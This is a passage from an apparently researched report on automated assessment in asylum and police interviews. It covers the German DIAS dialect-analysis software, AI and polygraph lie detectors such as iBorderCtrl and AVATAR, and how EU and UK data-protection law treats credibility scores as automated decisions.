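The share was 30.9% for Syrians. Syrians had a very good chance of protection at the time, which gave others a reason to pose as Syrian. But eastern Syrians whose dialect resembles Iraqi Arabic would also raise the figure, and the statistics do not separate the two explanations.

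The figures for Sudan and Yemen are more worrying, because DIAS has no separate model for either country.

| Did not support the applicant | 2020 | 2021 | January–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| All countries | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

Yemenis very probably did not suddenly become eight times as likely to lie about their origin. One possible explanation is that DIAS had classed Yemeni speech as Gulf Arabic and stopped after the BAMF first trained the models in 2021. Another is that caseworkers began to record "other dialect" as a result against the applicant. The percentages for 2022 are imprecise because they could come from as few as 18 Yemenis and 17 Sudanese, but chance is a poor explanation for such a large change.

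Older figures for individual offices show the same pattern. Up to November 2018, about half the people tested in Eisenhüttenstadt came from Sudan or Chad, and 61 of the 112 results recorded there did not support the applicant. In Heidelberg, where most of the people tested came from Syria, Tunisia, Algeria, Iraq or Morocco, only 2 of 354 results did not support the applicant. That is suspiciously low, because with an error rate of 15%, DIAS should have contradicted about 53 applicants even if everybody had told the truth. Caseworkers entered these results by hand, often after the interview, so some may have recorded their final judgment of the applicant's origin instead of what the report showed.

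### Analysis by linguists

Since the 1990s, Germany has used linguists to check where asylum seekers come from, as DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017) reports. The BAMF can still commission such an analysis if doubts remain after the interview. It makes a new recording of about 30 minutes and sends it to an outside expert. The government says the expert's report has evidential value and carries more weight than a DIAS result.

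A linguist can also explain a result. If an Afghan applicant uses Iranian pronunciation but Afghan words for household objects, the linguist can point to both and suggest that the applicant grew up in an Afghan family in Iran. A percentage for Farsi does not show which features of the speech led to the result or what might explain them.

An international group of linguists published guidelines for such work in 2004. According to the guidelines, language analysis cannot reliably establish nationality or citizenship, but it can sometimes support reasonable conclusions about where a person was socialised, meaning where the person learned to be a member of a community. The guidelines require qualified linguists, and being a native speaker is not enough. They also tell experts to express their certainty in words such as "likely", and never as a percentage, because the evidence does not justify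 that precision. DIAS gives percentages for dialects, and it would be a mistake to read them as percentages for a person's origin, which the guidelines forbid even experts to give.

Linguists also make mistakes, but there is little German evidence on how often. Of the 292 analyses that the BAMF commissioned in 2017, 160 (55%) confirmed the origin that the caseworker suspected. These figures don't show how often the linguists were right.

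Even when DIAS contradicts the applicant, the BAMF commissions an expert analysis only in exceptional cases, and it does not count these cases. According to the BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), linguists do not recheck individual DIAS results. It would be useful to send linguists a random sample of results that contradict applicants, along with some that support them, to find out how often the linguists disagree with DIAS.

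### How much the report counts

The BAMF maintains that a DIAS result is one indication among many, not proof. The caseworker considers it together with the interview, any documents and the rest of the file. The BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, its instructions for administrative staff, describes the analysis as an optional aid. A result that supports the applicant, as most do, can help someone without papers, just as phone data can.

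But the government also said in 2018 that dialect is often the only clue to an applicant's origin apart from their own statements. In those cases, caseworkers have little else to weigh against the report. Beck adds that the BAMF could not explain precisely how caseworkers weigh the result. It also does not properly train them in how DIAS works technically, its limits, or how to avoid relying on it too heavily.

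The report is supposed to influence the interview, and the government says it allows caseworkers to ask specific questions about origin. This is reasonable if they ask openly where the applicant has lived and which languages the family speaks, since the answers may explain the result. But an applicant whose claimed origin conflicts with the DIAS result may face many more questions about streets, food and local politics than one whose claim matches it. More questions give a truthful person more chances to make a mistake, which the caseworker may then treat as confirmation of the report.

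Nobody outside the BAMF can tell how often this happens. In 2018, the government had no figures on how many contradicting results ended in a refusal. It had said evaluation results would come in the second quarter of 2018, but in July 2022 the BAMF still described an evaluation as planned. The technical university in Nuremberg carried out an external evaluation in 2024, but as of June 2026 the BAMF had not published the results.

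The BAMF also refuses to release its data protection impact assessment because it fears that applicants could learn how DIAS works and practise the features of a more favourable dialect. This concern is legitimate, but the authorities have taken it too far before. In 2018 the government classified the number of recordings for each dialect because the figures might help people cheat, and in 2022 it published those same figures. The published answer also names the suppliers of the recordings, which weakens Vallorani's complaint that the origin of most of them is unknown. It does not show whether the recordings represent the regions and minorities within each country, which is her more important point.

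### Other European countries

Germany is the only country that actively uses this kind of software in asylum cases, according to Beck, but others are interested. The BAMF demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland, which both joined a European pilot project on language analysis with Austria, Finland, Sweden, Lithuania, Greece and the Netherlands. The project tested how authorities could exchange recordings. The BAMF sent anonymised samples to the Netherlands for linguists to examine, but did not give the other countries access to DIAS.

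Statewatch's *Automating Authority* reports that the EU's asylum agency is developing its own tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from their speech. A shared tool could draw on recordings from more countries and might cover dialects that DIAS lacks. But an error in it would affect applicants across the EU, and calling its result "nationality" would repeat the confusion the linguists' guidelines warn against.

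### In court

German courts have not yet settled how much weight to give a DIAS report. In December 2017 the government knew of no court review of a decision involving such a report, and Beck found no pending cases about DIAS in June 2026. An applicant who appeals against a refusal can still dispute the report as a piece of evidence. German administrative judges weigh evidence freely, so they can give it little weight or none.

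In *MN and KY* (2014), Britain's Supreme Court considered speech analysis by human experts. The Home Office had relied on reports from Sprakab, a Swedish company whose analysts remained anonymous. The court allowed such reports as evidence but rejected general guidance on how much weight tribunals should give them. Judges have to examine the analysts' expertise and reasoning in each case. That would be difficult with a DIAS report, which contains percentages and details of the recording but no reasons.

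## Inferring lies from the face, voice and body

DIAS uses the sound of a person's speech to estimate where they grew up. Other programs use the voice, face or body to estimate whether the person is lying. None of them measures a lie directly. They measure things like a pulse, a blink or the pitch of a voice, and get from there to a lie through three assumptions:

1. Lying causes more stress or takes more mental effort than telling the truth.
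2. Stress and effort change the body in ways that a sensor can measure.
3. In an interview, hardly anything except lying causes the same changes.

### Fear, grief and the interpreter

Lying is often stressful, because liars fear exposure and have to keep their story consistent. But someone who has told the same false story for months may need little effort to tell it again. Telling the truth can also take effort, for example when an asylum applicant has to remember a date from six years ago and give it in a second language.

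Stress is well known to speed up the heart, make the skin sweat and tighten the muscles of the throat, which raises the pitch of the voice. Illness and medicines can weaken the physical signs of stress. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, keep the pulse low, and Parkinson's disease can make a face almost motionless.

The idea that hardly anything besides lying causes the same changes is the weakest of the three. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* cites a 2003 report by the US National Academies, which found that the bodily responses a polygraph records can accompany deception but also occur for other reasons. Police and asylum interviews involve many such reasons. An innocent suspect may be terrified of prison. An applicant who describes being tortured may shake because she is reliving it, or speak in a flat voice as if it had happened to somebody else. In some cultures,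 people lower their eyes to show respect to an official. An interpreter lengthens the pause before every answer, and an applicant who understands a little of the officer's language may react before the translation begins, so software can link her reaction to the wrong words.

Grief can make a truthful person fail a lie detector test. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, whom police in New Jersey accused of a robbery in 2006. He offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence, but his mother died just before the test. He failed, and the police refused him a second one. At his trial, the lieutenant who had tested him called the device a reliable "truth indicator". The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced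 faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

Research also gives little support for detecting lies from visible behaviour. *I Told You So!*, a study of beliefs about lying, summarises an analysis in which DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of deception across 120 studies. Nearly 75% of the signs had no relationship with lying, and most of the others had a weak one.

### How a comparison-question test works

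A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Examiners often use it for a comparison-question test:

1. The examiner goes through the questions with the suspect in advance. Relevant questions concern the crime, such as "Did you take the money from the till?" Comparison questions concern past misdeeds that almost everybody has committed, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" The examiner steers the suspect towards answering no to these, and expects that answer to be a lie or at least to worry the suspect.
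2. The examiner asks the questions several times while the polygraph records.
3. For each pair of questions, the examiner compares the two reactions in each type of recording and gives a number from −3 to +3. The number is positive if the reaction to the comparison question was stronger and negative if the reaction to the relevant question was stronger.
4. The examiner adds up the numbers. Under one common rule, +6 or more is a pass, −6 or less is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive.

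This design accounts for general nervousness, because a nervous person reacts to both kinds of question, but not for fear of one particular accusation. An innocent man knows that only the question about the till could send him to prison, so he may well react more strongly to it than to the question about his past. A guilty man can improve his score by biting his tongue during the comparison questions.

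*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1985 review that found only 10 of 250 polygraph studies rigorous enough to use. Under narrow conditions the test did better than chance, but it made many errors, both clearing liars and flagging truthful people. The polygraph examiners' own association claims an accuracy of 80% to 94%, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026).

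The concealed-information test uses the same instrument to look for knowledge instead of lies. For example, if only the police and the thief know that the stolen ring was in a blue box, the examiner can ask about red, green, blue and white boxes. A suspect who repeatedly reacts most to blue probably recognises it. This method is better founded than looking for lies, because an innocent person has no reason to react more to blue than to the other colours. But it works only if the detail has stayed secret, and it is of little use for checking an asylum account, because the officer has no such detail to ask about.

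### Cameras, microphones and combined scores

AI changes how examiners collect and score these signals. Each heartbeat sends a little more blood into the skin of the face, which then absorbs slightly more light. People cannot see this change, but a camera can record it and software can use it to estimate the pulse. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, note that most such methods perform significantly worse with uncontrolled lighting, movement, different cameras and different skin tones. An asylum office would therefore need separate error rates for the people it interviews, as it would for speech recognition.

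Eye trackers use infrared light to follow where a person looks. Voice analysis measures pitch, loudness, pauses and hoarseness. An older kind, voice stress analysis, looks for tiny tremors that supposedly appear when people lie. O'Shea and colleagues conclude that it performs no better than chance.

A machine learning model can combine dozens of these signals into one score. It learns how to weight the signals by training on recordings of people whom researchers have labelled as liars or truth-tellers. This requires no theory of lying, but the model will also use any other difference between the two groups.

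AI also makes it cheap to test people. A polygraph session takes at least an hour and a half and needs sensors on the body, so testing every traveller at a border this way would cost too much. An AI kiosk could question them all, but a smaller share of them would be lying than of people selected for a polygraph, so a larger share of the kiosk's flags would be wrong.

### iBorderCtrl

From 2016 to 2019, the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a border screening project. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam before their trip, and a real guard later saw a score.

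The lie detector in iBorderCtrl, called Silent Talker, came from Manchester Metropolitan University. It divides a video into one-second pieces and records 38 features in each, such as whether the left eye is half closed. A neural network gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive):

score for an answer = sum of the scores for its usable seconds ÷ number of usable seconds

An answer counts as deceptive at +0.05 or above and as truthful at −0.05 or below. In between, the result is "unknown".

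O'Shea and colleagues tested it on 32 people. The 15 truth-tellers packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions about themselves and the suitcase. The 17 liars received a false identity, and a helper hid something forbidden in their suitcase, such as soap powder to represent drugs. The liars were following instructions and risked nothing if the system detected their lies.

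The network classified about 96% of the material correctly when it had trained on other seconds from the same people's interviews. Each person lied or told the truth throughout, so the network could have got this result partly by recognising the person. The researchers then left out one liar and one truth-teller, trained the network on the other 30 people and tested it on those two. Over nine such runs, accuracy averaged 76% for truth-tellers and 74% for liars.

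Even these figures are unreliable. Results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%, so replacing one participant could move an average by up to 10 points. The researchers also set the cut-offs by hand, using data from the same experiment.

Another problem is that seven of the ten women were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men, so the network could gain accuracy by rating women as more likely to be lying. The results of the nine runs fit this explanation. Average accuracy was 87% for lying women but only 57% for lying men, and the only truthful woman had the worst result of all the truth-tellers, at 38%. The sample is too small to establish whether the network did this.

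If these error rates held at a real border and 20 of every 1,000 travellers lied, the system would flag about 15 liars and 240 honest people, so only about 6% of the flags would be right.

A reporter tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). She answered honestly, but it judged four of her 16 answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. If the system judges 24% of truthful answers false, an honest traveller can expect about four such errors in 16 answers. The Intercept got her result only by making a data access request.

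Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, note that the project never published the results of its tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. They also report that psychologists disagree about whether fleeting facial movements reveal deceit or only suppressed emotion. They concede that this dispute would matter less if the system were accurate enough, which makes the unpublished field results the more serious gap.

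DeBandt's *Breyer Case* describes a lawsuit for the project's documents by Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who sat in the European Parliament. In December 2021 the EU's General Court partly annulled the EU research agency's refusal to release them, because the agency had not fully examined his request and had withheld too much. The court still let the agency protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should override those interests, but lost in the Court of Justice in September 2023. That court did criticise part of the earlier reasoning, finding that a project's duty to respect fundamental rights does not prove that it respects them, so the duty alone cannot justify keeping documents secret.

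### AVATAR

The American counterpart is AVATAR, a kiosk that the University of Arizona developed with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports 258 interviews at the Mexican border in Nogales with people applying to use a faster border lane. The kiosk asked yes-or-no questions and analysed only the voice. It compared each answer with the same person's other answers, so that it would not flag someone just for being nervous throughout. The tests examined whether the kiosk could conduct interviews but did not measure whether its flags were right.

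Accuracy figures come from a separate experiment in which 37 European border guards went through a mock checkpoint (Elkins, Derrick and Gariup, 2012, *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*). Four played imposters with a wrong date of birth on their visa. The system caught all four and wrongly flagged two others, for a reported accuracy of 94.47%. A program that cleared everybody would have been right about 33 of the 37, or 89%. The researchers report no test of the system's rule for flagging people on anyone new.

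Much of the result depended on how long people looked at the date of birth. The four imposters looked at it about twice as long as the others on average, but their times varied so much that one or two of them probably caused most of the difference. They were also the only ones shown a wrong date, and an honest refugee whose papers contain a clerk's mistake might look at it just as long. Average vocal pitch and pupil size, two traditional signs of stress, did not distinguish the imposters from the rest.

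The EU border agency Frontex sponsored a further trial in Romania, according to the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* reports that the developers later claimed a success rate of 60% to 75%, and that the American department found the system too slow for operational use. In San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018), Elkins called the system fully ready for use, but also said that "there is no Pinocchio's nose" and that people from different cultures respond differently to questioning.

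### Current products and plans

Companies still sell tools that claim to detect signs of lying from the body. SensAI Veritas, for example, has launched a screening product that asks questions and analyses the answers as people give them. Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis* reports the company's claim that an ordinary camera can measure blood flow and variations in heart rate, which its algorithms interpret as possible signs of deception or concealed information. The article lists immigration and border control among the possible uses. The company calls the results prompts for further investigation, not evidence of lying. The article gives no accuracy figure and does not establish whether the method is reliable.

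The Pentagon wants to modernise the polygraph tests it gives its staff and applicants. Its plans include automated scoring and sensors that don't touch the body, at a cost of about $30 million through 2031. In July 2026 an official said researchers had trained the models mainly on laboratory volunteers, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). After critics objected, the agency in charge said its current research did not analyse voices or facial expressions, although earlier slides had described work on deceptive speech.

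### Tests on unfamiliar people

Two recent competitions tested how well lie-detection models work on video from new sources. Teams trained their models on video from laboratories, courtrooms and, in the second year, a television game, and the organisers tested them on video from elsewhere. In the 2025 competition (Lin, Ma and colleagues, *SVC 2025*), 21 teams took part and the best three reached accuracies of 62%, 60% and 59%. People are usually right about 54% of the time. In the 2026 competition (Zhu and colleagues), 18 teams took part. The winner reached 71%, but the next two reached only about 57%, and their very low scores on another measure suggest that they labelled nearly every clip the same way.

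The winner's 71% is an improvement on human judgement, but police cannot use it to predict results in their interview rooms. The game-show contestants were lying for fun. The stakes were higher in the courtroom clips, but their labels are doubtful because researchers inferred who had lied from the outcome of the trial, so a wrongly convicted defendant would count as a liar.

High stakes can make some signs of lying stronger, as Lin and colleagues note, so a real liar may be easier to detect than an actor. But high stakes also frighten people who are telling the truth. Staged experiments measure the false flag rate on relaxed volunteers whom nobody seriously suspects, so that rate is the result least likely to hold in practice. Developers cannot easily correct the rate with recordings of real interviews, because they seldom know who lied. Text-based models have a similar problem. *Leveraging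 natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (2026) reports that conventional models did very well on synthetic data but much worse on real high-stakes answers.

### A reason to ask another question

Even a weak signal could be useful if officers use it only to decide where to ask again. This is a better argument for developers to make than the claim that their systems detect lies. Nunamaker and colleagues designed AVATAR's flags for this purpose. Officers watch faces and listen to voices anyway, and most people are poor at detecting lies that way. The figures from iBorderCtrl's small experiment imply that a flag would triple the odds that someone is lying. That would be a better guide than most officers' hunches, and an extra question may be only a small burden on an honest person.

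The argument fails if the signal detects painful subjects instead of false answers. Suppose a woman speaks calmly about her school and her job, then trembles when the officer asks about her arrest. Comparing her with her own normal behaviour makes the arrest stand out even more, but distress is to be expected there if she is telling the truth. The arrest is also central to her claim, so the officer would have asked about it without any software, and the flag adds only suspicion.

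As with DIAS, further questions can also lead a truthful person to make mistakes. Researchers could test the defenders' argument fairly by giving some officers real flags and others randomly placed ones, then comparing how many lies each group uncovered that independent evidence confirms. The iBorderCtrl and AVATAR studies did not do this.

### Lie detectors in criminal courts

Countries differ on whether a criminal court may hear a polygraph result.

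| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that comparison-question tests are completely unsuitable as evidence |
| Canada | The Supreme Court excluded polygraph results in 1987, but a confession after a test can be admissible |
| England and Wales | Criminal courts do not accept results as proof of guilt or innocence, though some released offenders must take tests as a condition of their release |
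| United States | Most courts exclude results; New Mexico lets judges admit them under certain conditions |
| Japan | Courts can admit results, and police mainly use the concealed-information test |

Most American courts exclude polygraph results because of doubts about their scientific validity, according to Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* (2026), but police there still use polygraphs in investigations. Mervilus's jury heard his result because New Jersey admits such evidence if both sides agree beforehand. Japan's position is easier to defend than New Mexico's because a test for secret knowledge has a stronger basis than a test for lies.

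A test result can influence a case even if it is kept out of court. A suspect who is told he failed a polygraph may confess, and Undark reports concern that polygraphs contribute to false confessions. Police could use a score from a camera in the same way.

### Why the EU's emotion recognition ban does not cover these interviews

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that emotions include intentions, and that the ban covers only systems that use biometric data such as a face, voice, gaze or heartbeat. A camera-based lie detector can therefore count as emotion recognition, while a program like VeriPol, which analyses only text, does not.

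The ban applies only to work and education. The guidelines mention lie detectors as a police use of emotion recognition, and say that systems outside those two areas are high-risk but not banned under this rule. In the European Commission's examples for police software, analysing tiny facial expressions during an interrogation is also high-risk, and even a transcription program that only flags changes in tone may count as emotion recognition.

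The ban is narrow. In the guidelines' example of a call centre, it stops an employer from tracking the emotions of its staff but not those of its customers. By the same logic, it would stop an asylum office from using emotion-tracking software on caseworkers or interpreters but not on asylum applicants, and a police force from using it on people applying to become officers but not on suspects.

The reasons for the ban apply at least as strongly in these interviews. The Act's preamble cites weak science, cultural differences and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A job applicant can usually leave, while a suspect may be in custody and an asylum applicant has to answer. Legislators still chose to regulate police and migration uses rather than ban them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Act itself limits the ban to work and education, so a court could hardly extend it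 to police questioning.

Other rules still apply, including data protection law and the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. In asylum cases, using a lie detector would also conflict with the EUAA's instruction to caseworkers not to judge applicants by their demeanour, since demeanour is much of what the detector measures.

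## When an output has legal effects on the person

A flag from a lie detector does not by itself change anyone's rights. An officer can ignore it, or respond by asking another question or making an arrest. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, which are changes to a person's rights, duties or legal status, or that affect the person about as seriously. Asylum offices and police forces rarely use fully automated decisions. The law is harder to apply when an officer signs a decision that a program's output has largely determined.

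### The tests for asylum offices and the police

Asylum offices in the EU come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if the person never objects. Automated processing includes profiling, which is any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability, so using AI to score an applicant's credibility is profiling.

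There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Only the last is realistic for asylum, because applicants who depend on the authority can hardly consent freely. Decisions that use data about religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or health must meet further conditions. Nearly every asylum claim contains such data.

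The regulation does not define legal effects. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities give refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship as examples (summarised in Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). A decision can also be significant without changing any right, for example if it affects someone's circumstances for a long time or leads to discrimination.

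The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, applies to the police. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise such decisions only with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

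Article 22 of the GDPR does not contain the word "adverse", which suggests that it covers favourable decisions too. An EU asylum office would therefore need a law authorising automated decisions even to grant protection automatically in clear cases. Norway's immigration directorate, for example, has automated some approvals of family immigration and citizenship, while a caseworker handles every application the system does not approve.

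In its *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, mentions increased surveillance as a typical adverse effect. Its example of a person significantly affected by a decision is an airline passenger who cannot board because of a blacklist. Trivial effects do not count, so one extra question in an interview would probably not be enough.

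The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) reported that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change.

### A credit score as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA itself.

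The CJEU disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Automated profiling produced the score, and the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Because the bank drew strongly on the score, the score played a "determining role" and was itself a decision under Article 22.

The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

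The same score can therefore be a decision or mere information, depending on how a bank uses it. Verfassungsblog points out that this is awkward for a credit agency because it must inform people before processing their data, when it may not yet know how a bank will use the score.

### From credit to credibility

The SCHUFA judgment does not make every credibility score a decision. Palmiotto notes that the case was clear-cut because there was evidence that the banks had little discretion in practice. Similar evidence about asylum offices is mostly missing, including for DIAS, the German speech analysis program.

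Data on how often caseworkers follow a DIAS result would help show whether it decides if they believe an applicant's stated origin. On the assumptions used earlier for the 2021 tests, about 60 of every 100 applicants whom DIAS contradicted had told the truth about their origin. Caseworkers who weighed the evidence independently should have believed many of these 60. If caseworkers disbelieved 95 of the 100, that would suggest that they had let the DIAS result decide the question, whereas disbelieving 40 would suggest that they had not.

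Credibility checks are also less directly tied to the final decision than credit scores are. SCHUFA's score estimates whether someone will repay, which is what the bank wants to know. A dialect score bears on where an applicant grew up, and the authority still has to decide on nationality and the risk of persecution. But one finding can decide the whole case, because an office that doesn't believe a man is Syrian may never seriously consider what would happen to him in Syria. The court's broad reading of "decision" could cover a score that determines such a finding.

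The argument about the gap in protection is weaker here because the German asylum office (BAMF) both runs DIAS and decides the claim, so an applicant can question the authority that has the information. The gap could reappear if the EU's asylum agency calculated nationality scores for national offices, or if police passed a score to a prosecutor who did not know how the software worked.

The SCHUFA reasoning probably applies if an asylum office almost always follows a program's negative result, even when a caseworker signs every refusal, but probably not if caseworkers regularly depart from the result for good reasons. The judgment interprets the GDPR, but Article 11 of the police directive also covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, so courts may well read it the same way.

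### British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling led to the decision.

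Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation can now generally make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if it informs the person, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the decision.

This changes less for asylum than it seems, because most asylum refusals would fall under a stricter rule. If a decision is even partly based on data about matters such as religion or political opinion, the organisation may automate it only with explicit consent or under conditions that include a substantial public interest.

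The police have more freedom. Under sections 50A to 50D of the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, the rules for police cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The police can also omit all four safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

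These sections therefore do not prevent a police force from letting a program make an adverse decision first and having an officer examine it later, without telling the person. Criminal procedure limits this more effectively. For example, an English constable who arrests someone without a warrant must personally suspect that person on reasonable grounds.

It is still unclear how much an officer must do for their involvement to be meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, uses the new definition in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Its draft guidance also proposes a broad meaning of "decision", according to the law firm Wiggin. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO refers to evidence that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can settle the question by regulation for particular kinds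 of case.

The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews would probably fall outside these rules, because a caseworker makes the decision. A summary that omits the central event could therefore contribute to a wrongful refusal that does not legally count as an automated decision.

### From automatic refusal to clerical help

Whether Article 22 or Article 11 applies depends on how an authority uses an output. The table lists these uses, starting with the one that affects the decision most.

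| Use of the output | Example | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| It produces the outcome automatically | Software refuses everyone whose stated origin DIAS contradicts | Yes |
| The decision draws strongly on it | Caseworkers may depart from DIAS but almost never do | Probably, under SCHUFA |
| It is one piece of evidence | A caseworker weighs a phone report against documents and the interview | Usually not |
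| It changes the procedure or the questions | A flag leads to a second interview | Usually not, unless the change itself seriously affects the person |
| It helps with clerical work | Software sorts a file by date | No |

An output in one of the bottom rows can still do great harm. An applicant can lose the case because of a wrong transcript, even though transcription looks clerical. DIAS can also appear in several rows, because its report first shapes the interview and then becomes evidence in the file.

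Palmiotto argues that the law's focus on solely automated decisions misses most of what happens in migration cases. She adds three categories:

- Automated triage sorts cases for staff. British software, for instance, assigned applications from EU citizens to caseworkers according to their skills and experience.
- Automated suspicion marks people for investigation. The Home Office uses a program to sort couples into red and green groups and find sham marriages. A couple it marks as high risk may face interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days before they can marry.
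- Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Two sisters who had received protection in Canada as Somalis lost it mainly because of a comparison of photographs by facial recognition software, which suggested that they were Kenyans. Canada's Federal Court later set that decision aside.

These categories are useful because each falls under older rules that apply whether or not a machine is involved. Suspicion must be reasonable, and people must be able to respond to the evidence against them. The CJEU took a similar approach in cases about software that searches air passenger and telephone data for possible terrorists. It required staff to re-examine each hit individually before taking any measure against the person, and did not first ask whether the decision was solely automated.

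Palmiotto goes too far, however, in saying that automated suspicion is not a decision under Article 22 because an official chooses what to do next. If officials investigate every couple in the red group, the flag is in effect a decision to delay the wedding, and a 70-day delay could well be a significant effect. SCHUFA makes it harder to dismiss the flag as mere preparation, and how free the official really is to ignore it matters more than how it is classified.

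Her taxonomy also has no obvious place for summaries. A summary influences which evidence the caseworker notices, but it isn't used to sort cases or accuse anyone, and it normally proves nothing. A category for software that rewrites or filters the record would cover summaries, translation and transcription.

### A false flag at the police station

Suppose a man in Seville reports that someone attacked him from behind and stole his phone, which he says is insured. He is telling the truth, but a program like VeriPol, which scored robbery reports by their wording, flags his report as false.

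If an AI check flags a robbery victim's statement and an officer asks him to go through the robbery again, the flag has had no legal effect yet. He still has the legal status of a victim, and his rights are the same as before.

Software flags a man's robbery report as possibly false. An officer questions him, finds his answers unconvincing and begins to suspect that he invented the robbery. Article 457 of the Spanish Criminal Code imposes a fine for a false report that sets off proceedings. The suspicion changes his legal status, because Article 2(3) of Directive 2013/48/EU gives a person who becomes a suspect during police questioning a suspect's right to a lawyer. If the officer formed the suspicion by examining the report and the man's answers, the decision was not solely automated. If the software opened a case against everyone it flagged, Article 11 of the police directive would probably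 prohibit this unless a law authorised it.

The police may also want to search his phone for messages about the insurance. Since the CJEU's Landeck judgment, a court or independent body must normally approve this first. Under Article 18 of the Spanish Constitution, the police need his consent or a court order to search his home, unless they catch someone in the act of committing a crime. Either search interferes with his rights and has a legal effect.

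An arrest has a legal effect on the person. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a reasonable suspicion, which the European Court of Human Rights defined in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v United Kingdom* (1990) as facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. A flag based on the word "insurance" is weak support for such a suspicion. It indicates that people who used the word in earlier reports were more likely to be lying, but it is little evidence of whether this man was robbed. A camera recording that shows him alone at the time would be much stronger evidence.

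A charge changes his legal position again, and a conviction brings a punishment. The prosecution has to prove that he invented the robbery, and the score would be of little help in court. Spain's Interior Ministry gave that reason for abandoning VeriPol. By the time of a trial, though, the file may contain an admission he made when an officer confronted him with the score.

If the police believe the flag, they may also stop looking for the robber. Article 11 of Directive 2012/29/EU gives victims a right to a review of a decision not to prosecute, although national law can limit this right for less serious crimes. The man would have to use it while defending himself against the accusation of lying.

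How police record the flag matters at every later step. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes how the output of police software can enter a prosecution file and later become evidence in court. Article 7 of the police directive requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and to send information about reliability with the data. "A program with a 5% false flag rate marked the report as doubtful" is a better entry than "the complainant gave a false report", because a prosecutor who reads only the second cannot know that it came from a program.

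### When an officer presents a wrong output as fact

Experiments on false evidence show how an officer who says "the system shows that you invented this" can get a false admission without making any threat.
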